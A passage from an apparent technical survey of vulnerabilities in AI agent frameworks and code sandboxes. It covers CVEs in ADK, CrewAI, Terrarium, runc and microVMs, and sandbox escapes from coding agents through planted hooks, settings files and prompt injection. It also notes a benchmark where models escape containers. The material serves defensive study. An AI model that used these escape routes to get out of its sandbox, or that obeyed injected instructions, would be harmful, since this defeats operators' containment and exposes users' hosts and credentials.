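Google has, however, acknowledged a very similar flaw. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google Agent Development Kit (ADK)* (2026) reproduces a CVE record that Google published in April. The flaw, CVE-2026-4810, combined missing authentication with code injection, so anyone who could reach an ADK server could run code on it without logging in. It affected local installations and Google's cloud services, and has a CVSS score of 9.3. Google fixed it in version 1.28.1 and told customers to redeploy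 their agents, since upgrading a developer's own copy doesn't change an agent already running in the cloud. CVE-2026-4810 may not be the flaw Check Point reported, which still had no CVE in August, according to *The Runtime Is the Bug*.

In September, Google disclosed another ADK flaw, CVE-2026-79696, with a CVSS score of 10. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker without a login run code through the web interface's feature for replaying test sessions. The cause was an incomplete denylist of Python standard library modules. The denylist in Semantic Kernel's search filter was also incomplete. The ADK flaw affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.6.0, and version 2.7.0 fixes it.

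### Fixes that leave no public record

The Check Point researchers also broke the separation between customers in Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on shared machines, and could read other customers' secrets. Tal says Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws and paid generous bounties but, citing the project's policy, issued neither a CVE nor an advisory. The two Check Point cases in Microsoft Agent Framework and ADK also have no CVE.

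A cloud provider can fix its own servers without its customers having to do anything, but Cloudflare also distributes the software behind Workers as a package that others can host themselves. Some of those users will have pinned their software to a specific version of a component. Tal objects that someone who pinned the January version could not learn from the release notes that the June version fixed critical flaws.

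*The Runtime Is the Bug* describes a similar outcome for coding agents. The researcher Aonan Guan found that instructions planted in GitHub content could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub expose secrets. All three companies paid bounties, including $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, but none of the findings had a CVE or public advisory when The Next Web reported on them in April.

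Security scanners rely heavily on CVE numbers to match known flaws to the software an organisation runs, though they can also use other sources, such as vendors' advisories. A flaw without a CVE number also can't be listed in the KEV catalogue, even if attackers exploit it. CVE counts understate how many serious flaws researchers have found in agent software, by an amount that depends partly on each vendor's disclosure policy.

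### AutoJack and trust in local connections

Developers often don't require a login for a service that accepts connections only from its own machine (localhost), because they assume outsiders can't connect to it. This assumption fails when an agent on the same machine opens web pages written by outsiders.

Microsoft demonstrated the problem in June 2026 with an attack it named AutoJack. The target was AutoGen Studio, an interface for building and testing agents with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft's research division. A development version included a service that started MCP servers on the developer's machine so that agents could use their tools. The service had three weaknesses:

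1. It accepted connections from any page that appeared to come from localhost.
2. It never checked for a login. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped this service on the assumption that the service would do its own check, but nobody had written one. Turning on authentication in the settings made no difference.
3. It ran whatever command the connection request contained, without checking that the command started an MCP server.

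In Microsoft's demonstration, a developer asks a simple agent to summarise a web page. The agent opens the page in a browser on the developer's machine, and a script on the page connects to AutoGen Studio and makes it start a program under the developer's account. The demonstration starts a calculator, but an attacker could choose a different program.

The first weakness is in how AutoGen Studio checks where a connection comes from. When a script opens this kind of connection, the browser reports which site the script came from, so AutoGen Studio would have rejected a connection from a malicious site that the developer visited in an ordinary browser. According to Microsoft, a page opened by the agent passes the check because it inherits the local identity of the agent's browser. This explanation is incomplete, since the agent's browser would normally report the site's address too, but the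 demonstration succeeded from start to finish.

AutoJack doesn't fit neatly into either of the two starting positions for an attacker. The attacker has no network access to AutoGen Studio, and so begins by getting an agent to open a page. A script on the page then carries out the attack, without the model having to follow any instructions there. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would help only if those instructions were what sent the agent to the page. In the demonstration, the user supplied the address and the agent opened it as asked.

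The fix stores the command on the server instead of accepting it in the connection request, and applies the general login check to the service. Microsoft also advises developers to require a login even for local services, restrict which programs these services can start, and run browsing agents under a separate account or in a separate virtual machine.

Few people were exposed. Microsoft said the vulnerable code had never been in a release on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release versions there, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. A normal installation doesn't select pre-releases, so only people who had asked for one, or who had built AutoGen Studio from its source code, were at risk. In June the fix was available only in the source code, so people with a pre-release had no patched package to install. Microsoft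 reported no attacks.

### Old code and unsafe fallbacks in CrewAI

A framework also inherits flaws from the open-source packages it includes. Tal describes one in CrewAI, which read PDFs with a vulnerable parser from around 2005. CrewAI's developers called a function that extracts text, and Tal doubts they realised that the parser also processed the document's images, fonts, compressed data and embedded actions. An attacker only had to supply a document for an agent to read. Defences against prompt injection don't help, because the parser handles the file before any of its text reaches the model.

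A flaw in such a package can affect every framework that includes it and every agent built on those frameworks. The agents' operators may not know the package is there. An agent stays exposed until the package's maintainers release a fix, the framework's developers update their version pin, and the agent's operator upgrades the framework.

The framework's version number doesn't always show whether an installation is vulnerable. The ADK flaw from September lets an attacker take over a server only if the server also has pytest, a common package for testing Python programs.

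Porat also reported four flaws in CrewAI's own code, which appear in the CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). The centre helps researchers and vendors coordinate disclosure, and its note has the number VU#221883. Two of the flaws are classic web-application mistakes in tools:

- CVE-2026-2285: the tool that loads JSON files didn't check the path it received, so it could read other files on the server.
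- CVE-2026-2286: the search tools didn't check the addresses they received, so they could fetch content from internal systems and cloud services.

In an ordinary web application, an attacker would send a file path or web address directly to the server. In an agent framework, the attacker can plant text that causes the model to supply the path or address as a tool argument. Reading the file or requesting the address can expose credentials, because files on a server often contain keys and many cloud machines can get temporary credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach.

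The other two flaws concern the Code Interpreter, CrewAI's tool for running generated Python. It normally ran code in a Docker container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. If it couldn't reach Docker, it switched to a weaker sandbox within Python that relied on a denylist of modules. The list omitted a module that lets Python call functions written in C, and code could use those functions to escape the sandbox (CVE-2026-2275). CVE-2026-2287 covers the switch itself. An operator who had set up Docker could lose its protection without noticing if Docker stopped running.

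CrewAI responded that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. But it accepted that the switch was silent and that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. Checking for Docker does little good if the tool runs the code anyway when the check fails. A tool that fails closed would refuse to run the code until Docker was available again. This would inconvenience users, but they would see an error and know that something was wrong.

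No complete patch existed when the centre published its note on 30 March 2026, almost three months after notifying CrewAI. CrewAI planned to add the missing module and related ones to the denylist and to consider an option to fail closed. A longer denylist would still have had the same weakness as in Semantic Kernel.

By 20 May CrewAI had removed the Code Interpreter. It had also added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, so each tool's developer no longer has to write them. Operators can switch these checks off. CrewAI now directs users who need to run generated code to external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona, so those users' protection depends on how well these products isolate the code.

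## How sandboxes isolate code and how the isolation breaks

CrewAI now recommends two products for isolating code, E2B and Daytona. E2B gives each sandbox its own kernel, while Daytona normally uses containers, which share the host's kernel.

The difference matters because a program has to make a system call, a request for the kernel to act on its behalf, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, and a flaw in how the host kernel handles one of them can give an attacker the whole machine. Sandbox designs differ mainly in how much of the host kernel untrusted code can reach and what an attacker must break to get there. From weakest to strongest in design, the four main types are:

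| Type | What stands between the code and the host kernel | What has to fail for an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions inside a language runtime | Limits on the objects and functions the code can use | Any one object or function that leads past the limits |
| Container | The host kernel's own separation of processes | The container's setup, or any part of the host kernel the code can reach |
| Userspace kernel | A program that answers most system calls itself | That program, and then usually the part of the host kernel it can still reach |
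| MicroVM | A guest kernel, the processor's virtualisation features and imitated hardware | The imitated hardware, or the host kernel's virtualisation code |

Operators often put one type of sandbox inside another, so an attacker who escapes the inner one may still be confined by the outer one.

### Language runtimes and the Terrarium flaw

The weakest design runs untrusted code inside an ordinary program and relies on the programming language to restrict it. These sandboxes start quickly and use few resources. CrewAI's fallback sandbox and the guards around Semantic Kernel's search filter both worked this way and failed because their denylists were incomplete.

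Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere for running Python code written by language models, had a better foundation. According to SourcePulse's *cohere-terrarium by cohere-ai*, it used a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, running inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. WebAssembly code works in its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it. Terrarium also gave the Python code a temporary in-memory file system.

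The flaw, CVE-2026-5752, was in an object that Terrarium passed across this boundary. Software written for web browsers expects a "document" object that represents the current page, so Terrarium supplied an imitation. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) traces the flaw to the developers' use of an ordinary JavaScript object as the imitation. Such objects inherit properties from a shared parent, and code in the sandbox could follow the chain of inheritance to the internal functions of Node.js, which can run operating-system commands.

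This attack works without breaking WebAssembly's memory isolation. As with Semantic Kernel's filter, giving untrusted code one object also gives it everything reachable from that object. An imitation document with no parent would have blocked this particular attack, but developers who rely on such a boundary have to examine every object that crosses it, and check again whenever the language or a library changes.

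According to CERT/CC, the vulnerability lets an attacker run commands as root (administrator) within the container where Terrarium runs. The CVE record describes this as code execution with root privileges "on a host process", which refers to the Node.js program that contains the sandbox, not the host machine. From the container, the attacker could read environment variables, which often hold credentials, and contact databases and internal services on the container's network. CERT/CC mentions an escape from the container only as a potential further step.

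OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3. The version of CVSS used there raises the score when, as here, an attacker can cross from one security boundary into another. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* (2026) includes a September estimate of about a 0.2% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days. The estimate comes from EPSS, a system that forecasts exploitation.

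CERT/CC notified Cohere in February 2026 and published its note in April. Cohere fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1, then archived the project, so any later flaws will go unfixed. The CVE record that CIRCL reproduces lists 1.0.1 as the affected version, so a vulnerability scanner that relied on the record could flag the fixed version and miss the vulnerable ones.

### Containers and runc's recurring flaws

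The host kernel gives the processes in a container their own view of files, other processes and the network. It also limits their memory and processor time, and can withhold some of the root account's powers. On most systems, a program called runc sets this up, and Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use it by default.

Code in a container makes system calls directly to the host kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, gives the example of CVE-2024-50264, a memory error in the kernel's code for communication between virtual machines and hosts. Code in a container can attack the vulnerable code in the host kernel directly, while code in a microVM can attack it only in its own guest kernel. Code in gVisor, a userspace kernel, mostly can't reach it.

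Isolation can also fail during setup. While runc prepares a container, it has root privileges on the host but works with files that an attacker may have supplied. If the attacker replaces one of those files with a link to another file at the right moment, runc may act on the wrong file. This is a race condition, because the result depends on whether the attacker makes the change before runc's next step.

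Many of these attacks target procfs, a set of virtual files through which the Linux kernel reports information and accepts settings. Some settings affect the whole machine. One determines which program the kernel runs after another program crashes, and the kernel runs it on the host with full privileges, even if the crash was in a container. To protect such files, runc "masks" them by mounting something harmless on top. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), masking is mainly a defence against privileged users inside the container.

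In November 2025 runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that defeated these protections. The advisory, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, gives their causes:

- **CVE-2025-31133:** runc covered sensitive files with the container's own null device, a special file that discards whatever programs write to it. An attacker who replaced the device with a link could make runc expose a procfs file for writing instead of hiding it. If the device was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive file uncovered.
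- **CVE-2025-52565:** runc made a similar mistake when it set up the container's console, the device for text input and output.
- **CVE-2025-52881:** runc applies labels from AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that restrict what a process may do, by writing to procfs. An attacker could redirect the write to a different file, so that the container started without its restrictions or runc changed a dangerous setting.

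The third flaw shows why these problems keep coming back. In 2019 an attacker could redirect the same write to a fake file outside procfs. The maintainers' fix checked that the file was in procfs, but not that it was the right file. They knew a better attack was possible, had discussed it publicly at conferences, and were working on a broader fix when researchers reported the flaw. This time they audited every place where runc writes to a file.

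Rashidi describes an older runc flaw, CVE-2024-21626. While starting a container, runc left a handle to a host directory open, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files. Here too, the attacker reached the host through the privileged setup process, although this flaw did not involve masking or labels.

All three 2025 flaws require the attacker to influence how the container is set up, for example by supplying its image (the packaged files it starts from) or its Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image). An agent that only runs Python in an image the operator chose doesn't normally have this influence. A platform that builds images from its users' Dockerfiles gives it to those users, and a coding agent allowed to build containers from a stranger's repository gives it to the stranger.

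Sarai credits Tõnis Tiigi, an engineer at Docker, with exploit templates showing that this route works and needs only a Dockerfile. Sarai is more cautious about CVE-2025-52881 on its own, calling a full escape "plausible". Escape is easier when the flaws are combined, because the third can switch off the AppArmor or SELinux restrictions that might have stopped the other two.

Each flaw has a CVSS score of 7.3, but Sarai notes that this score applies to runc itself and would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, explains why in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). An attacker who escapes onto one Kubernetes machine may gain control of the agent software that manages that machine, then of every other container there, and possibly of the whole cluster.

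Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc contain the fixes. Operators can also enable user namespaces, a kernel feature that treats root inside the container as an ordinary account outside it. The kernel then blocks the writes to procfs that the first two attacks need. For the third flaw, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root privileges, because runc makes the harmful write.

Switching from runc to another engine would not have been a reliable fix. The maintainers found similar flaws in two alternatives, youki and crun, and describe the mistakes as very easy to make. LXC, another container system, appears to have had similar bugs, but its developers don't count them as security flaws because their policy is that a container without user namespaces is fundamentally insecure.

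### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Containers that use graphics processors (GPUs) need extra privileged software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the host's GPUs and drivers available inside a container by running a helper program with root privileges on the host while the container starts.

In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in this helper with a CVSS score of 9.0. The helper accepted environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) from the container's image. A malicious image could use one to make the helper load the attacker's code and run it as root on the host. Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered the flaw and demonstrated a full escape. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it.

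Updating runc doesn't help, because the mistake is in NVIDIA's helper. The attacker must again control the image, and many GPU cloud services let every customer run their own. Because GPUs are expensive, these services often run several customers' containers on one machine, so a customer who escaped could read the others' data and models. On a machine that runs only the operator's own images, an attacker would first have to tamper with one of them.

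### Userspace kernels

The best-known userspace kernel is Google's gVisor. When sandboxed code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles it with its own implementation of Linux, which runs in a process called the Sentry. For example, a program that requests the list of running processes gets the Sentry's list.

The Sentry still needs the host kernel for some work, such as obtaining memory. It limits itself with seccomp, a Linux feature that makes the kernel reject every system call not on a list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 calls on the Sentry's list. An attacker therefore usually has to find a flaw that gives control of the Sentry, then a second flaw in the host kernel reachable through those 84 calls.

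One flaw can be enough for an escape if the filter's list of allowed system calls is wrong. The only gVisor vulnerability that the study classifies as an escape, CVE-2018-16359, occurred because an early version of the filter allowed a call that renames files on the host.

gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. It doesn't implement some newer or less common kernel features, such as io_uring, a fast way to read and write files. A program that tries to use io_uring on gVisor gets an error. Omitting io_uring protects the host, because it has had a series of serious flaws, but a package that an agent installs may not work.

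### MicroVMs

In a microVM, sandboxed code makes system calls to a guest kernel that only that virtual machine uses. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the sandbox, because the processor prevents the guest from reading the host's memory.

On the host, KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the virtual machine. A program called a virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor, imitates the machine's disk, network card and other devices. The guest has to communicate with both, so a flaw in either can let code escape to the host.

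An attacker who takes over the monitor must still get past other defences to control the whole host. Firecracker's seccomp filter limits the monitor to 55 system calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which develops Firecracker, also supplies a program called the jailer, which confines the monitor's process as a second line of defence.

Three flaws disclosed in 2026 have featured in discussions of microVM security, but none is a publicly demonstrated escape by code in a guest:

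**CVE-2026-5747** is a flaw in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) explains that a guest could change an active device's settings and make Firecracker write outside the correct area of memory. The attacker needs root inside the guest, which agent code often has. The likely result is a crash. Running code on the host would require further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The flaw exists only when PCI support is switched on, and it is off by default. Anthropic reported the flaw, and versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. AWS stated that none of its own services were affected.

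**CVE-2026-1386** is a flaw in the jailer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count it as an escape, but code in the guest can't begin the attack. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker must be a user of the host who can already write to the jailer's folders. That user could plant a link there, and if the jailer ran as root, it would overwrite another file on the host as it started. This could give a limited account on the host more privileges. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) recommends upgrading to version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1, or restricting access to the folders.

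**CVE-2026-45782** is the most serious of the three, with a CVSS score of 8.9. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026), a guest could send Cloud Hypervisor two disk requests with the same identifier. If the requests finished in the wrong order, Cloud Hypervisor released a block of memory that the host kernel was still using. The flaw requires asynchronous disk access, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov report is on by default. The project's advisory warns that an attacker could turn the memory error into a full escape, but the study found no published exploit that does this. A researcher from Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, discovered the flaw in a manual audit. Versions 51.2 and 52.0 fix it.

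Researchers have, however, demonstrated escapes through KVM. The technical post *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* describes a race condition in KVM's code for imitating an interrupt controller (the component that signals a processor when a device needs attention) on ARM processors. An unprivileged guest could exploit it to run code in the host kernel, and the researchers reproduced the attack on an ARM-based NVIDIA computer. They found that Firecracker from version 1.13.0 and the version of Cloud Hypervisor they tested both expose the vulnerable component to guests. Those guests can therefore reach the flaw, but this doesn't show that anyone has completed the attack from a Firecracker sandbox.

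The paper also tested urunc, which runs small specialised virtual machines, and found that it was not vulnerable. Its seccomp filter stopped the monitor from creating the component through KVM, and the component became available when the filter was removed. The filter was meant to limit what an attacker could do after taking over the monitor, but here it also kept the guest from reaching the flawed code.

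Exploiting a second KVM flaw, CVE-2026-64561, requires nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape*, an attacker with root in the guest could create a nested machine, use it to attack the host kernel, and then read the memory of every other guest. Operators can prevent this attack by turning off nested virtualisation, which few agents need.

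Both flaws are in the host kernel, so an attack can succeed even if the monitor's code has no bugs and the jailer is configured correctly. A microVM reduces the amount of host kernel code that the guest can attack, but some remains, so operators have to patch the host kernel as well as Firecracker.

### What five sandbox products expose

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how products built on these engines behave with their default settings. They installed Daytona, gVisor and three microVM products (E2B, microsandbox and arrakis) on the same type of Linux server. In their threat model, taken from the UK AI Security Institute, a single operator runs hostile code on its own machines. The model excludes attacks between customers, attacks on the control server and side channels, in which code infers secrets from effects such as timing. Side channels can matter on shared machines. The study cites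 2023 experiments by Weissman and colleagues, who found a processor leak that worked between Firecracker microVMs but not between ordinary processes on the same hardware.

To measure contact with the host kernel, Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded the system calls that each engine made while the sandbox repeatedly ran a short Python data-analysis program. They also read each engine's seccomp filter, which shows all the system calls the engine is allowed to make. They tried to reach 14 kernel features from inside each sandbox, all of which have a history of serious flaws or help attackers exploit such flaws. Finally, they ran 28 checks for information about the host, such as its processor model.

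| Product | Engine | Kinds of host call observed | Kinds of host call permitted | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | runc | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | 1 |

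A kernel feature is "reachable" if a request from the sandbox got as far as the code for that feature. To exploit the feature, an attacker would also need an unpatched flaw in that code and a way past any other defences.

Daytona and microsandbox both score 11, but a flaw in one of those features is a much more immediate danger to the host in Daytona, where the requests reached the host kernel. In microVMs such as microsandbox, they reached the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploited one of the features would usually control only the virtual machine and would still have to escape from it. Microsandbox's missing filter is a greater concern than its 11 features, because an attacker who took over its monitor could make any system call to the host.

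The study attributes E2B's score of 7 to Firecracker's strict filter. This is probably wrong, because the filter restricts Firecracker's own calls to the host and doesn't affect the calls that guest programs make to the guest kernel. A likelier cause is the setup of E2B's guest, which the researchers observed gives ordinary users access to far fewer devices than the guests in arrakis or microsandbox.

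One feature of arrakis could affect the host directly. Programs in its guest can open the device that controls KVM, which means nested virtualisation is available. The researchers sent the device three harmless queries and got genuine answers, but didn't try to create a virtual machine. On a host with an unpatched kernel, access to the device would supply the main precondition for the attack in *Zapscape*. The researchers couldn't determine whether arrakis's developers intended to expose it.

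Leaked details about the host help an attacker choose an escape method, though they don't let code escape by themselves. Daytona's sandbox revealed the exact version of the host kernel, which an attacker can use to work out which published flaws still apply. It also revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which could show that two sandboxes are on the same machine. gVisor leaked the host's total memory and hardware model through files that it doesn't yet imitate fully.

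All these figures are for default installations in May 2026. A new release could change many of them, and some of the changes would take little work. For instance, the arrakis developers could remove access to KVM without replacing the engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov published their test programs, so operators can repeat the measurements on the version they use.

### Why Daytona blocks most hardening

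Operators can strengthen a sandbox by adding other Linux protections around the engine. The study considered seven:

- a seccomp filter
- an AppArmor profile
- an SELinux policy
- user namespaces
- removal of root's special powers, which Linux calls capabilities
- a rule that stops programs from gaining new privileges
- a limit on the number of processes

In Daytona, operators can't add five of the seven protections without changing the product's source code. Four are unavailable because Daytona's runner, the component that starts sandboxes, always starts them in Docker's privileged mode. This mode is meant for containers that need almost the same access to the machine as a program running directly on the host. It turns off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile, doesn't work with user namespaces, and lets programs gain new privileges.

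The fifth, the limit on processes, is a separate omission. Daytona lets operators limit a sandbox's processor time, memory and storage, but not its number of processes. Adding that setting would be a small change. Giving up privileged mode would be much harder, because other parts of the runner rely on the privileges it grants.

The researchers couldn't test SELinux, one of the two remaining protections, because their server used AppArmor. As for the other, Daytona did remove capabilities from the container's first process, but privileged mode can restore them to programs that start afterwards, including the agent's code.

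Because of this choice, Daytona's operators can't use user namespaces, which would have blocked two of the three runc attacks of November 2025 even on an unpatched system. They depend instead on a patched copy of runc, which Daytona's default installation included when the study examined it.

None of the other products blocks more than one layer. gVisor discards any AppArmor profile an operator assigns, but applies four of the other layers by default. E2B applies two, arrakis one and microsandbox none. gVisor relies on such layers for its basic isolation, while a microVM has them in addition to a separate kernel, so these totals aren't a ranking. The researchers judged which layers operators could add by reading the source code, and didn't test whether the products still worked with those layers added. For example, a microVM might not start inside a user namespace, because it needs access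 to KVM.

Excessive privileges are among the weaknesses that AI models can already exploit without human help. Rashidi's survey includes SandboxEscapeBench, which places a model in a container with a planted weakness, such as a misconfiguration, an unnecessary privilege or a known kernel flaw, and tests whether it can escape. Capable models found and used such weaknesses. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov reviewed the benchmark in May 2026, it covered only containers, so it didn't measure how much harder it would be for the same models to escape gVisor or a microVM.

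## Escapes through trusted files and helper functions outside the sandbox

An isolation engine restricts code inside a sandbox, but it doesn't control how outside programs handle files from the sandbox. If one of those programs runs a file written by sandboxed code, or saves it to a path specified by the code, the code has escaped even though the engine worked as designed. Patching runc or the host kernel doesn't prevent such escapes.

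### Semantic Kernel's download function

CVE-2026-25592, the second of the Semantic Kernel flaws that Microsoft's researchers disclosed, is in a plugin that runs Python code in a cloud sandbox called Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions. The agent runs on a different machine, so the plugin has helper functions that run on the agent's host and copy files between it and the sandbox.

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a label in the source code made the download function available to the model as a tool. Microsoft says this was an accident. One of the function's arguments set where on the host to save the file. Nothing checked that location, so the model could choose any folder that the agent's process could write to.

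An attacker who planted text for the agent to read could exploit this with two tool calls. The first created a malicious script in the sandbox, where it couldn't affect the host. The second downloaded the script into a Windows folder whose programs run automatically when the user signs in.

Microsoft's fix removes the label so that the model can no longer call the function, which is enough to stop the attack. It also adds a check in case developers call the function from their own code with a path that came from the model. To prevent path traversal, the function now resolves the full path before comparing it with an allowlist of folders. Versions of the .NET package before 1.71.0 are vulnerable.

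In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so planted instructions could make the agent copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

Hiding the download function had little effect on users, because an application can choose the folder itself. Coding agents are harder to protect this way because the model must be able to change files on the developer's machine.

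### Seven escapes from coding agents

A coding agent usually works in one project folder, called the workspace. A sandbox lets the agent's commands change files there and blocks most changes elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Only Codex and Cursor turned their sandboxes on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot left that choice to the user, and OpenCode had no sandbox. Codex and Cursor also offered to rerun a command without the sandbox if it failed inside.

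Other programs on the machine read the workspace too. A code editor looks for Python installations, checks the project's history and loads its settings, often automatically. Developers built these features assuming that a person had written the files.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published seven ways out of the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and two Google coding tools, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, group them into four types:

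| Type | Product | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files that host programs act on | Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| | Cursor | Rules protected Git's data by its usual folder name, but Git accepts other names | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| | Cursor | Commands in a settings file that the agent could write ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
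| | Antigravity | The host ran a task that the agent had defined in the workspace | Google lowered the severity |
| Incomplete denylist | Antigravity | The sandbox's rules for macOS allowed anything they didn't forbid | Google lowered the severity |
| Allowlist that checks only names | Codex | A "safe" Git command had options with harmful effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker | Fixed |

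The first Cursor flaw shows that the host's part in an escape can be routine. Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with its own interpreter and packages. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, runs that interpreter to identify it. To escape, the agent only had to replace a file it had permission to change.

CVE-2026-48124 involves hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. The settings file involved belonged to the hook system of Claude Code, another company's product, so Cursor's developers had to protect those settings as well as their own.

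The denylist and allowlist flaws are similar to the weaknesses of command filters. For example, Codex let a Git command run without approval because the command normally only displays past changes, even though its options could make it do more.

The Docker flaw is different because the agent can send requests to a privileged service instead of leaving a file for another program to find. This service runs in the background and starts containers when local programs request them. If a sandboxed agent can contact it, the agent can request actions that its own sandbox forbids. Blocking the agent from writing to the host's files doesn't help if the service can write to them on its behalf.

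Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs between agents and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in finding the built-in sandboxes inadequate. However, it lists fixes for five of the seven issues, and Google accepted the other two as valid. The number of issues per product is less informative because it depends on where Pillar looked.

Google lowered the severity because an attacker would need to deceive the developer or rely on them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* lists some places the instructions could be: a README file, a software dependency, a reported issue or a proposed code change. Developers handle these every day, and the winning attacks on coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin had to start from such material.

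The model may still ignore the instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Google's argument is therefore reasonable for attacks on one chosen developer, especially if the attacker gets only one try. Someone who plants text in a popular package gets many tries. In either case, a sandbox is meant for when the model does follow the attacker, so a way around it is still an escape even if the model is hard to fool, though that difficulty affects how urgently the vendor should fix it.

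### Settings files that sandboxed code can write

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, another security company, had described much of this pattern in April 2026 in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*. They call it "configuration-based sandbox escape". Code in the sandbox changes a file that controls how the agent starts, and the agent later acts on that file outside the sandbox. They found versions of the problem in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal.

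CVE-2026-25725, a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox, has a CVSS score of 7.7. The sandbox made the project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the sandbox started, and most projects don't have one. Code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook that would run with the developer's full privileges the next time Claude Code started in that project. One of the runc flaws had a similar cause, since runc skipped a protection when an expected file was missing.

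Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2, 16 days after the report. Developers using an older version could protect a project by creating the settings file themselves, which made the existing protection apply.

In Gemini CLI, code in the sandbox could write to the user's main settings folder, so a hook planted there would run in every project, not only the one where the attack began. The code could also immediately read the user's Google login token, which was stored in the same folder. If it had a way to send the token out, the attacker could gain access to the user's account and possibly to their Google Cloud projects.

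Gemini CLI had a separate flaw on Windows. When it looked for Docker or a similar program to start its sandbox, it also searched the workspace. A malicious program there with the right name would run on the host before the sandbox existed. An attacker could put the program in a repository, or use code inside the sandbox to write it to the workspace and then crash the session so that the developer would restart it. Cymulate published these findings after 90 days without a fix or a decision from Google.

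The Codex flaw also depended on the project having no Codex settings folder, in which case the agent's file-writing tool could create one without asking the user. One setting names a command to run after each of the agent's turns, such as one that shows a desktop notification, and Codex ran that command outside the sandbox. A user who checked would still have seen that the sandbox was on.

OpenAI closed the report as "informational". According to Kalendarov and colleagues, OpenAI said that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings file required the user's approval. They replied that injection was only the entry point, and that their demonstration showed no request for approval when the folder didn't exist. They say OpenAI never answered.

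OpenAI's first reason is weak because a sandbox should hold even after an injection has succeeded, which also limits Google's argument. The second would be a good answer if it were true in the default case, and anyone with the affected version could test that. Both reasons come from Cymulate's account, so OpenAI may have had a fuller argument.

Kalendarov and colleagues recommend that the sandbox always block writes to the agent's settings files, even if they don't exist yet. This is a small change to the sandbox's rules, but it protects only the agent's own files. It wouldn't have stopped Cursor's Python extension from running an altered interpreter, because the interpreter belongs to the project. For project files, Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before the agent changes anything that can trigger execution on the host, and running helper programs under the same restrictions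 as the agent. They also suggest recording whether a person, the repository or the agent created each file, which an editor currently can't determine.

### Code that runs before the user agrees

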